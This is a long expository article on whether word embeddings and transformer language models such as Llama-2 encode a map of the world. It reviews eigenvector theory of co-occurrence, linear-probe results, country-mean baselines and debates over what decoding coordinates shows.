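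Levy and Goldberg had not established what word2vec learns when its vectors have too few dimensions to match PMI exactly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked this out for a close approximation of word2vec. They simplified the quantity that training minimises and weighted the word pairs so that common words would not dominate. With these changes, training makes the dot products between word vectors the best least-squares fit to M.

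The solution depends on the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern, with one number per word, that keeps its shape when one multiplies the table by it. Every number is just scaled by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Vectors with 300 entries hold the 300 patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

entry k of word i = √(eigenvalue k) × (word i's number in pattern k)

The square root is there because a dot product multiplies two such entries together. In tests on standard analogy questions, using 200-number vectors trained on Wikipedia, accuracy was 68.0% for word2vec, 66.3% for vectors computed directly from M, and 50.6% for vectors computed in the same way from positive PMI. The paper did not test GloVe, so the theory's fit to GloVe vectors is less certain.

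Across the whole vocabulary, the strongest patterns are topics. The third pattern in word2vec is close to words like "located", "adjacent" and "bay", so it separates writing about places from other writing, without indicating where any place is. To see how places differ from one another, researchers can take only the place vectors, subtract their average (centring) and find the directions in which the results vary most, called the principal components. If the vectors have enough dimensions, these components correspond to the eigenvectors of the centred table for those places alone.

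### Three towns on a road

Take three towns, A, B and C, at 0, 50 and 100 km along a road, and suppose that M halves with each 50 km:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1) gives 1 × 1 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.75 for town A, ½ − ½ = 0 for B and −0.75 for C. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.75, so (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.75. Its numbers add up to zero, so centring doesn't affect it. This strongest component gives the order of the towns along the road.

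The pattern (1, −2, 1) gives (0.25, −1, 0.25). Subtracting the average leaves about (0.42, −0.83, 0.42), which is 0.42 times the original. This second component separates the middle of the road from its ends, so it measures curvature.

To get the vectors, scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Town A becomes (0.61, 0.26), B becomes (0, −0.53) and C becomes (−0.61, 0.26). A linear formula then recovers the positions exactly:

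kilometres along the road = 50 − 82 × (first entry)

The second component distorts the distances between the vectors. C is twice as far from A as B is, but the distance between the vectors for A and C is only 1.22 times the distance between those for A and B. The regression avoids this distortion by giving the second component a weight of zero.

### Why the components are waves

With more towns, the components turn into waves. Imagine many evenly spaced towns around a lake, so that every town has the same surroundings. Take a pattern that rises and falls regularly along the shore, and multiply the table by it. Each town's new value is a weighted sum of all the towns' values, with weights that depend only on distance. The two towns at distance a on either side of a town at position x have equal weights, and their values add up to

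sin(k(x + a)) + sin(k(x − a)) = 2cos(ka) × sin(kx)

where a larger k means a shorter wave. This is the town's own value, sin(kx), multiplied by a factor that is the same all around the lake. The same holds for every other pair of neighbours, so the multiplication returns the same wave, scaled. Every such wave is therefore an eigenvector.

Its eigenvalue depends on how the neighbours' values add up. In a long wave, nearby towns have almost the same value and reinforce one another. In a short wave, crests and troughs among the nearby towns partly cancel. Long waves are therefore the strongest components, provided that co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance. If it falls exponentially with a range σ, the eigenvalue is proportional to

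2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

so for short waves, halving the wavelength cuts the eigenvalue to about a quarter. When compression discards the weakest components, it discards fine detail first.

On a road with two ends, the longest wave rises from one end to the other and the next forms an arch, as in the three-town example. The rise flattens near the ends and can bend back a little, which squeezes together the towns near each end. On a map, the waves can run in any direction, and the strongest ones change slowly across the whole region.

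*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to spheres, which have no edges. On a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of waves, and the three simplest are the coordinates x, y and z that Konkol and colleagues' regression predicts. If places covered the Earth evenly and co-occurrence fell smoothly with distance everywhere, the three strongest components would directly give each place's position on the globe.

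### How many waves make a coordinate

A single wave is not a coordinate, because a coordinate should rise steadily. But a weighted sum of waves can come close to a steady rise, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum. If positions around the lake run from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61. Two waves give 0.76, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. Most of the remaining error is near the point where the coordinate jumps from 1 back to −1, as longitude does in the middle of the Pacific.

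Karkada and colleagues proved an upper limit on the best probe's squared error when it uses only the r strongest components. For many evenly spaced places whose coordinates wrap around, the limit shrinks roughly as 1/r along a line and as 1/√r on a map. It shrinks more slowly on a map because most of the waves there run diagonally and don't help predict either coordinate.

For a map and 300 components, the formula guarantees an R² of at least 0.93. Barenholtz got between 0.50 and 0.59 from word vectors with 300 entries, slightly less than the longest wave in each direction would give alone in the ideal case. The comparison is rough, because real coordinates don't wrap round in both directions and Barenholtz scored places that the probe had not been trained on. But it suggests that most of the 300 entries in real vectors encode things other than location. The theory explains why a linear formula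 works at all much better than it explains the formula's accuracy.

### What was tested on places, and what on dates

Most of the evidence in the 2026 paper comes from dates. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them, and the same is true of years. The word vectors for months form a circle and those for years form a rippled curve, both close to the predicted shapes. Similar shapes appear in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

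Karkada and colleagues tested decoding only on years. They repeatedly trained a probe on the word vectors of 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on the rest. As they gave the probe more components, its error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. Its error on the other years rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training examples, but penalizing large weights removed that peak.

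Their geographic test used the 48 contiguous American states and did not decode the coordinates of any places. They built a theoretical table in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states. Because the states aren't evenly spaced, they computed the table's strongest components numerically. They drew these components as coloured maps next to the strongest ones from word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. The maps look alike, with values that change gradually across the country. For Gemma, they left out the strongest component because it tracked how many tokens a state's name has.

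This is weaker evidence than the results for dates. They both compared the maps and chose the two constants in the theoretical table by eye, without a score for the comparison, though they report that other constants give similar patterns. A table with no translation symmetry could also have produced gradual patterns, for example if states co-occurred strongly within regional blocks and more weakly with neighbouring blocks. The states are also a favourable case, since they share a language and a national government.

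Wave-shaped components can also have other causes. *Inducing Fourier Geometry* (2026) describes a model of stars, trained on data from six surveys, with a penalty that pulls the vectors of similar stars together. The penalty produced waves in the model's vectors for all six surveys, including three whose raw data did not have them. Waves in word vectors therefore don't prove that the text behind them had the symmetry.

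### Why the months survive erasure

The months still form a circle after the entries for every pair of months are erased from the co-occurrence table. This should not happen if the circle came only from how often months are mentioned together.

Karkada and colleagues explain it with a hidden variable, the time of year that a passage is about. Every seasonal word has a time of year at which it is most common, and it becomes rarer as the passage moves away from that time. Suppose "December" and "ski" both appear at 1.5 times their usual rate in passages about winter and at 0.5 times in passages about summer, and that there are equally many of both. If the words are otherwise independent, they co-occur at

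½ × (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25

times the chance rate. "Beach" has the opposite pattern, so it co-occurs with "December" at 0.75 times the chance rate. With a smoothly varying time of year instead of two seasons, the co-occurrence of two words depends only on how far apart their peaks are. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the hidden variable, and it applies to all seasonal words, not just to months.

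The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words. Erasing the pairs of months changes at most 144 of the table's 625 million entries, far too few to disturb a pattern that thousands of words share. When the table is compressed, this pattern determines the months' vectors, and their dot products come close to the erased entries. In a smaller test with only the months and some helper words, the error in the recovered circle fell as the number of seasonal helpers grew. Using four times as many roughly halved the error.

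The experiment replaced entries in the finished table with the value expected by chance, although the paper's abstract describes this as removing all the sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting those sentences would also remove mentions of "ski" next to "December" in sentences that also contained "January". Chiang and colleagues did delete sentences, and most of the accuracy on well-known capitals remained.

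Korchinski and colleagues had already given a similar explanation for that result. In their model, words have yes-or-no attributes, such as being plural or being the name of a capital, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The logarithm in PMI turns these effects into a sum, so each attribute has its own direction in the vectors. Analogies then follow from adding and subtracting attributes. They still work when the word pairs that exemplify them are removed, because many other words share the same attributes.

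The 2026 paper combines the two models and finds that the seasonal waves and the yes-or-no attributes occupy directions at right angles to each other. This is the other half of the explanation for why a linear probe works, because the probe can pick out the directions that vary with season, or with position, and ignore the rest. This separation depends on the attributes being independent of the season, which is plausible for grammatical number, but language and nationality are far from independent of position.

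For places, the hidden variable would be the location a passage is about, and the helpers would be words such as "monsoon" and "Swahili". This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Avery and colleagues, who found that standard models recover a map only if nearby cities are mentioned together more often. In their artificial texts, only the city names had locations, so once the cities co-occurred equally often, no shared pattern was left to recover the map from. In ordinary text, thousands of regional words could supply such a pattern.

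### Uneven spacing and borders

Cities cluster along coasts and rivers, so their spacing is uneven. If town C moves from 100 km to 150 km and M still halves with every 50 km, the entry for B and C falls to 1/4 and the entry for A and C to 1/8. The strongest component is then proportional to (1, 0.55, −1.55). The order is still right, but the gap between B and C is 4.6 times the gap between A and B, when it should be twice as large. Uneven spacing exaggerates clusters but preserves the overall arrangement, and a probe can correct some of the distortion by using the other components.

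Borders are a more serious problem because they break the symmetry. If C is back at 100 km and a border between B and C halves the co-occurrence of any two towns on opposite sides, the entries for C are again 1/4 and 1/8, and the whole table is identical to the one for the unevenly spaced towns. The border has the same effect on these counts as an extra 50 km of empty road. This matches Gupta and colleagues' finding that German and Spanish cities were much too far apart in real vectors.

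Some evidence suggests that the symmetry roughly holds within a single country. For example, a gravity model fits joint mentions of Dutch towns well. The symmetry looks much weaker across the world, where Gupta and colleagues found that the distance between two cities accounts for only about 20% of the variation in their vectors' cosine similarity. By comparison, Storan and colleagues found that the interval between two months accounts for 87% of the variation in M across a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Part of the difference may come from the method, because fitting a straight line to cosines is a cruder test than averaging M by interval.

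Storan and colleagues also show how much the symmetry depends on the kind of text. In the same Wikipedia sample, the co-occurrence of star and constellation names was almost uncorrelated with the objects' separation in the sky (0.01). Many of these names have other meanings that are more common in Wikipedia. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.45, and the resulting vectors placed the objects roughly correctly on a sphere. The researchers picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their correlations were significant, so the result shows that text can have this symmetry, but not how common it is.

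A probe could get a high R² on a worldwide list of places even if the word vectors only grouped places by country, with no regular relation to distance, because 96 to 97% of the variation in Barenholtz's coordinates lies between countries. Holding out a continent is a better test. If the vectors' strongest components were position on the globe, weights learned on four continents should work reasonably well on the fifth. With GloVe and word2vec vectors, they did worse than predicting the average. The jump in longitude at the 180° meridian makes extrapolation harder, but latitude has no such jump, and predictions of it failed too.

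Translation symmetry may therefore describe how places co-occur within a country or a region that shares a language better than it describes how they co-occur worldwide, where it may be a poor description. One could test this by plotting M against distance for many pairs of cities, with separate curves for pairs in the same country and in different countries. If the symmetry held worldwide, the two curves would coincide. Karkada and colleagues plotted M against the interval for months and years, but not against distance for places.

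It is also unclear how much of this carries over to transformers. The proofs concern word vectors, and the evidence for transformers is that the shapes look similar. Context also changes the shapes in transformers. The word vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because the word is also a verb, and Gemma's activation for "May" is off the circle in the same way when the word is given alone. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the activation moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers.

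## How much more do probes recover from transformers than from word vectors?

Word vectors and transformer activations can have similar shapes even if a probe recovers much more accurate coordinates from one than from the other. Comparing their accuracy requires fitting the same kind of probe to both, on the same places. The places come from Gurnee and Tegmark, who asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or also coherent representations grounded in the real world.

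In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark took the names of 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The places include towns, lakes, islands, buildings and railway stations, but none whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. They fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of models, and tested them on places left out of the fitting. R², averaged over latitude and longitude, was 0.881 for the model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 0.896 for the one with 13 billion and 0.911 for the one with 70 billion. Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off.

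### The case for a grounded model

Gurnee and Tegmark took these scores as evidence for grounded representations, and ran several checks. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network raised R² on the world list by at most 0.02. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy.

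They also checked whether the probes had learned one formula for cities and an unrelated one for lakes. They measured this with proximity error, which for Lisbon is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lisbon than Lisbon's own prediction is. Perfect predictions score 0 and random ones 0.5. When they left a whole type of place out of the probes' training data, the 70-billion-parameter model's proximity error on that type rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of the formula carries over from one type to another.

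A probe cannot show whether a model uses the information it contains, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons, the units inside a transformer's layers, whose weights resemble those of the probe. They found some that track the location of both cities and natural features. They then switched off one of these neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model and looked for the passages where its next-token predictions worsened most. These passages were about climate, and in the worst case the probability of the correct token, a code for a tropical climate, fell to about an eighth of its original value. Switching off another neuron mostly affected sentences such as those about one of the oldest cities "in Europe".

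This is evidence that the model uses geographic information when it generates text. It's weaker evidence that the information takes the form of coordinates, because a neuron for "tropical" and a neuron for "European" would produce the same results. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the representations as basic ingredients of a world model and don't claim to have found a full one.

### What they made of the earlier work

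Gurnee and Tegmark did not fit their probes to word vectors. Instead, they criticized earlier studies of geography in text, including those by Louwerse and Zwaan, Gupta and colleagues, and Konkol and colleagues, which they said "only consider a few hundred well known cities and obtain fairly weak correlations". This criticism is fair to Louwerse and Zwaan but less fair to Gupta and colleagues, who used 1,645 cities and predicted the distances between them with a correlation of 0.88.

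Barenholtz wrongly reports that this objection was about *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, the 2021 comparison of word2vec with five transformers. The objection would not have applied to that study, which covered 3,527 cities. Gurnee and Tegmark discuss the 2021 study separately and attribute its finding of "limited" geographic information to the small size of its transformers, the largest of which had 345 million parameters.

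They were right that larger transformers would do better. But without knowing how well word vectors would do on their own list, we can't tell how much of an R² of 0.9 requires a transformer.

### The same places with both kinds of vector

Barenholtz got the number by fitting probes to averaged word vectors, using the same places and the same training and test split. Barenholtz also extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model trained on less than a sixth as much text. The best layer of each model was chosen without using the test places.

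The Llama-2 probe reached an R² of 0.87 on all the test places, close to the original 0.88. For the New York City probe, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 0.218 with Llama-2-7B, nearly the same as Gurnee and Tegmark's 0.219.

The table gives Barenholtz's results for the 6,690 test places that have a GloVe vector. The last two columns are within-country correlations, explained below.

| | R², latitude | R², longitude | Within countries, latitude | Within countries, longitude |
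|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Country-mean predictor | 0.96 | 0.97 | – | – |

Probes explain about half of the variance in the coordinates when trained on word vectors, and seven-eighths when trained on Llama-2-7B. For latitude, the figures are 47% with GloVe and 88% with Llama-2. The difference is far too large to be due to which countries happened to be in the test set.

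The greater length of the activations doesn't explain the gap either. An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries and a GloVe vector has 300, so the Llama-2 probe has many more weights. But when Barenholtz kept only the 300 strongest components of the activations, R² fell only to 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude.

Layer 0 is the fixed vector that a transformer assigns to a token before it takes any context into account. At this layer, probes on both transformers do about as well as probes on the static vectors, so the transformers' advantage must develop in later layers. This result is a little surprising, because the layer-0 figures use only the last token of each name, which for "Riverside County" may be just "County". But even "County" is a clue to location, since a large share of the places with that word in their names are American.

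Averaging the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in a name helps very little. For Llama-2-7B, it gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The later layers therefore do more than pool the clues in the separate tokens. They may recognise the whole name. A model that recognises Los Angeles can draw on what its training text contained about the city, while averaging "Los" and "Angeles" combines everything the two words mean elsewhere.

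### How far the country alone would get you

The last row of the table shows a country-mean predictor, which uses no language model. It takes each test place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country. It therefore gives Marseille and Lille the same position, somewhere in the middle of France. Even so, its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any Llama-2 model.

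These scores are possible because places on a worldwide list differ in location mainly by country. Even scores this high allow large errors. If the latitudes on the list have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, their variance is 625. The country-mean predictor, with an R² of 0.96, leaves 4% of that variance unexplained, which is 25. Its typical error is the square root of 25, or about 5 degrees of latitude (555 km). By the same calculation, an R² of 0.88 corresponds to a typical error of about 960 km, and GloVe's 0.47 to about 2,000 km.

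Gurnee and Tegmark had seen that a probe could produce a good map of the world from country membership alone. Suppose a transformer's activations contained a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and nothing else about location. A probe could give the feature for Norway a weight equal to Norway's average latitude and do the same for every other country. The arrangement of the countries would then come from the training coordinates, not from the model.

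The country is also easy to infer from many names on this list. About a quarter of the places originally had a state or province after their names, and Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". "Iowa" then contributes to the averaged word vector, and the transformer processes it before the last token.

### Order within countries

The within-country correlation tests whether the predictions contain geographic information beyond country membership. It is calculated by subtracting each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates, then correlating the differences.

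Milan, Rome and Palermo are at latitudes of about 45.5, 41.9 and 38.1. Suppose a probe predicts 52, 50 and 48. All three predictions are much too far north. But relative to their average they are +2, 0 and −2, while the true latitudes relative to theirs are about +3.7, +0.1 and −3.7, so the correlation is almost perfect. A probe that predicted 42 for all three cities would have much smaller errors, but its predictions would contain no information about the cities' order. The country-mean predictor also gives every city in a country the same latitude, so it has no within-country correlation.

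Within countries, GloVe's correlations of 0.06 and 0.05 are close to zero. Llama-2-7B's are clearly higher, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, but they account for only 12% and 5% of the variation. The correlations for latitude are much higher within continents, at 0.80 for Llama-2 and 0.33 for GloVe, though the country-mean predictor scores 0.92.

Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right countries. As further evidence, Llama-2's R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude when Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. This averaging removes all predicted differences between places in the same country, but it also corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country. The correction raised R² much more than the loss of detail within countries lowered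 it.

However, the list itself partly determines this conclusion. Only 3 to 4% of the variance lies within countries, so even a perfect ordering within every country could add no more than 0.04 to R². Any large gain in R² on this list must come from differences between countries, whatever the model has learned.

Gurnee and Tegmark's separate list of places in the United States avoids this problem because it covers only one country. R² on that list was 0.799 for Llama-2-7B and 0.864 for Llama-2-70B. These scores suggest that the activations contain much more detail within countries than the worldwide probe uses. Knowing each place's state might account for much of the score, but the probes did better than chance even on states left out of their training data. On a list of places in New York City, R² was only 0.219 for the smallest model and 0.359 for the largest. Barenholtz's comparison does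 not include the American list, so it is unknown how well word vectors would do on it.

### Taking the country out of the activations

Barenholtz also looked for order within countries more directly, by removing country identity from the transformers' activations. This roughly means averaging the activations of all the places in a country and subtracting that average from each of them. When a new probe was fitted to what remained, the within-country correlations for Llama-2-7B were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23 before the removal, even though the probe's R² was 0.01 or less. For Pythia, the correlations after the removal were 0.47 and 0.49, again with an R² of 0.01 or less.

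The low R² and the high correlation describe the same result. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for 0.55² ≈ 30% of the variation within countries. That variation is only 4% of the total, so the correlation accounts for about 1% of the total variation.

The correlation probably rises because, with differences between countries removed, the new probe can reduce its error only by ordering places within each country. Nearly all of the squared error on a worldwide list comes from confusing one country with another, so the ordinary probe is fitted with weights that separate countries well, even if they scramble the places inside them.

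The activations of both transformers therefore contain a fair amount of information about where places are inside their countries, but it is less clear how much more they contain than word vectors do. Barenholtz tested this by also removing the part of the remaining activations that the static vectors could predict. The correlations for Llama-2 fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Word vectors thus contain some of the transformer's information about where places are within countries, but most of it is either missing from them or can't be recovered with a linear formula.

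A simpler comparison would also remove country information from the GloVe vectors and fit a new probe to them, but Barenholtz reports this procedure only for the transformers. GloVe's 0.06 comes from an ordinary worldwide probe, so it should be compared with Llama-2's 0.35, not 0.55. GloVe's correlation might also rise if its probe no longer had to separate countries.

### Vectors for places instead of names

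Part of the transformers' advantage may come from names like "Kobe", whose word vector mixes the port with the basketball player. A transformer can use the whole of a longer name to work out which place it refers to. To see how much of the gap this explains, Barenholtz used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. The port and the player have separate articles and so have separate vectors, which are as static as GloVe vectors.

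The next table covers the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The within-country figures are again correlations.

| | R², latitude / longitude | Within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
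| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

The entity vectors have about the same R² as Pythia and about 0.1 less than Llama-2. They also order places within countries about as well as Pythia does. But their median error is 2,448 km, about twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's.

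R² can hide a difference like this because it squares the errors, which gives a few very large ones a lot of influence. Suppose one probe misses each of ten towns by 10 degrees, so its squared errors add up to 1,000. Another probe misses nine of the towns by 3 degrees and the last by 30, for a total of 9 × 9 + 900 = 981. The two probes have almost the same R², but the median error is 10 degrees for the first and 3 for the second.

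Like the second probe, Pythia presumably places most names fairly well but a few on the wrong continent, perhaps because it confuses places that share a name. The entity vectors cannot make that mistake, but they place most towns only roughly. Barenholtz's plot of their predictions looks like a blurred version of Llama-2's map.

The share of Llama-2's advantage that comes from identifying the place depends on the measure. Wikipedia2Vec's averaged word vectors are the best baseline, because they come from the same text and method as its entity vectors. Replacing them with the entity vectors closes about 60% of the gap to Llama-2 in R² but only about 20% in median error, which leaves most of Llama-2's greater precision unexplained.

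The comparison also favors the entity vectors in two ways. A researcher looks up the correct article for each place, whereas the transformer has to infer from the name which place is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list, where the article on a small town normally links to its region and country. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can support a high R² once the place has been identified, not as a fair rival to a transformer. In other respects the transformers had the advantage. Llama-2, for example, learned from 2 trillion tokens, far more than all of Wikipedia contains.

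The places without an entity vector, about a tenth of the test set, are harder for every method. Llama-2's R² on them is about 0.70 for both coordinates, and GloVe's is 0.34 for latitude and 0.28 for longitude. The second table leaves these places out, so its scores are a little higher than they would be for the full test set. Llama-2's lead over GloVe on the omitted places is somewhat smaller for latitude and somewhat larger for longitude than in the table.

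### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz's hardest test holds out each of five continents in turn, fitting the probe on the other four and applying it to the fifth. This removes the neighbours that a random split leaves in the training data.

Every kind of vector failed, with a negative R² for both coordinates. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, while GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89. The entity vectors had the highest latitude score, −0.03, but scored −0.68 for longitude.

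The worst errors were in the Americas, where the probe had to predict longitudes far outside the range it was fitted to. When the Americas were left out of the training data, Llama-2's median longitude error there was 152 degrees. A typical place in the Americas is at about 90° west, so the probe put it at about 60° east, the longitude of eastern Iran. Almost all of the training places were in Africa, Europe, Asia or the western Pacific, where hardly any places are west of 30° west.

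If one direction in the activations corresponded to longitude worldwide, a probe fitted on four continents could in principle find it and extend it to the fifth. But many other directions would fit the same four continents, and regression does not select for the one that also works on the fifth. A direction that separates European from Asian vocabulary, for example, would do well on the training places but give a meaningless longitude for Mexico. The failure is therefore evidence against an easily found global coordinate in these vectors, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

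Extrapolation does not fully explain the errors. When Europe was left out of the training data, Llama-2's median error for European latitudes was 34 degrees, even though the data included Canada, northern China and Japan, which share latitudes with much of Europe.

Gurnee and Tegmark had run a milder version of this test by leaving out one country at a time. Llama-2-7B's proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.170, much worse but still far below the 0.5 of random predictions. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of the world and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They conceded that broader categories than countries could produce the same result. With Portugal left out, for example, a probe could still learn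 from Spain what southern European places have in common.

Leaving out a continent removes most of that help, but R² cannot show whether a probe preserved the continent's layout and only put it in the wrong place. Suppose a probe shifted every place on a missing continent by 30 degrees of latitude and otherwise arranged them perfectly. If latitudes again have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, R² would be 1 − 900/625 = −0.44, which is no better than the scores for several of the real probes. Barenholtz reports errors and R² for this test, but not the correlation between predicted and true coordinates within each missing continent, which would show whether the places kept their order.

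### Newer models

Barenholtz's largest transformer was the smallest version of Llama-2, a model now more than three years old. The only score for the 70-billion-parameter version is Gurnee and Tegmark's own 0.911, compared with 0.590 for fastText, the best of the averaged word vectors on the full list.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, fitted coordinate probes to 17 more recent models from five families, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. R² was between 0.43 and 0.68, and close to zero when they shuffled the cities' coordinates. These scores are lower than Llama-2's, but they come from only 45 cities, so each probe was trained on about 36 examples. The largest model did no better than the smallest, but this means little with so few cities.

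Wu and colleagues report that the map was the only one of the four findings they audited that held up in every model. Their control shows that the activations contain geographic information, but not that this information goes beyond word associations, since word2vec passed the same kind of shuffling test in 2021.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the still newer models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They trained the models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings, then fitted nonlinear probes to the activations. The probes located places within each city more accurately after this training than before. Because this compares the same transformer before and after this training, it doesn't estimate how much probes could recover from word vectors.

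No published study appears to compare coordinate probes on static vectors with probes on any transformer newer than Llama-2 using the same places, so it is unknown whether the gap has grown since 2023. Karkada and colleagues compare word vectors with Gemma 2 2B, but they examine the shapes of the strongest components for 48 American states, not the accuracy of coordinate probes. Barenholtz has released the code for the static comparison, which does not require access to the transformer.

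## Does the precedent undermine the claim that language models learn a map?

Barenholtz uses the comparison between word vectors and transformers to make an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec contain no map of the world.
2. A probe can decode coordinates from them.
3. So successful decoding does not show that a system contains a map.
4. The case for a map in transformers rests on successful decoding.
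5. So that case is incomplete.

The argument is aimed at the evidence for a map in transformers. Even if every step holds, transformers might still contain one.

An R² of 0.9 does not require a map any more than an R² of 0.5 does, because the country-mean predictor scores above 0.9. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that country labels could be enough to produce a high score. Word vectors add evidence that ordinary text statistics supply much of this coarse information.

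The case that transformers learn a map rests only partly on decoding. Barenholtz describes it as resting mainly on three observations about decoding: probes are accurate, their accuracy rises across layers, and it extends to places left out of the training data. But Gurnee and Tegmark also found neurons that affect the model's predictions about climate and about Europe, and Barenholtz explicitly leaves the neuron findings aside.

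Gurnee and Tegmark's most direct intervention was on dates. They took a neuron that tracks when works came out, fixed its activation at a series of values, and had Llama-2-7B complete the year in sentences about a famous song, a film and a book. Changing the activation changed the predicted decade for all three. They report no equivalent test for places.

### Do word vectors contain a crude map?

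The argument also assumes that word vectors contain no map, which was questioned in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to repeat Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, but trained the probe to predict positions on a globe. The average error was 535 miles (about 860 km). This figure leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not correctly name their country, so the remaining places are those a probe is least likely to put in the wrong country.

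One commenter, gabrielrecc, suspected that much simpler models would give a similar result and linked to Louwerse and Zwaan's newspaper study. The writer Gwern Branwen agreed that people had long extracted such information from word embeddings, but called the implications "a modus ponens/tollens thing". Modus ponens and modus tollens are two ways to reason from the same conditional, here "if a probe can decode coordinates from a system, the system contains a map". The experiments on word vectors are compatible with accepting this conditional and concluding that word2vec contains a map, or with being certain that word2vec contains no map and therefore rejecting the conditional.

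Inaccuracy is a poor reason to deny that word vectors contain a map, since a medieval world map can misplace cities by thousands of kilometres and still be a map. That a table of word vectors does nothing by itself is not an objection either, because an atlas also does nothing by itself.

A better reason to doubt that word vectors contain a map is that they might only group places by country, leaving the probe to learn where each country lies from its training coordinates. But the early studies recovered a rough layout of American cities without training on coordinates, so word vectors capture at least some of how places are arranged within one country. The claim that they contain no map at all is therefore too strong.

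The argument doesn't have to settle how inaccurate a map can be before it stops being a map. If word vectors contain a crude map that consists entirely of word associations, then decoding coordinates from a transformer doesn't show that it contains anything more, unless the probe recovers something that associations could not supply. This version of the argument is closer to what Barenholtz concludes.

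### Text as the route from the world to the model

Gurnee and Tegmark presented a choice between superficial statistics and representations grounded in the real world. Another LessWrong commenter, whestler, rejected this contrast. whestler argued that a model has to compress text to predict it well, and that if reality shaped the text, the simplest model that predicts it will look like reality. Such a model could infer distances between places that the text never mentions together.

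A system trained only on text has no other source of information about where Porto is, so any map it has learned must come from text statistics. Surveyors similarly draw maps from tables of measured angles and distances. Nobody would dismiss the resulting map as "just" measurements, though the table alone isn't a map. Finding geographic information in word counts is therefore not evidence against a model having learned a map from them.

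But the simplest model of a body of text also has to reproduce the text's distortions. If writers discuss Nauru in the same terms as Mauritius, a good model of their writing will treat the two islands as similar, even though they are in different oceans. Inferring relations between places that never appear together also does not by itself show that a model has learned a map, since LSA does this with a few million words of newspaper text.

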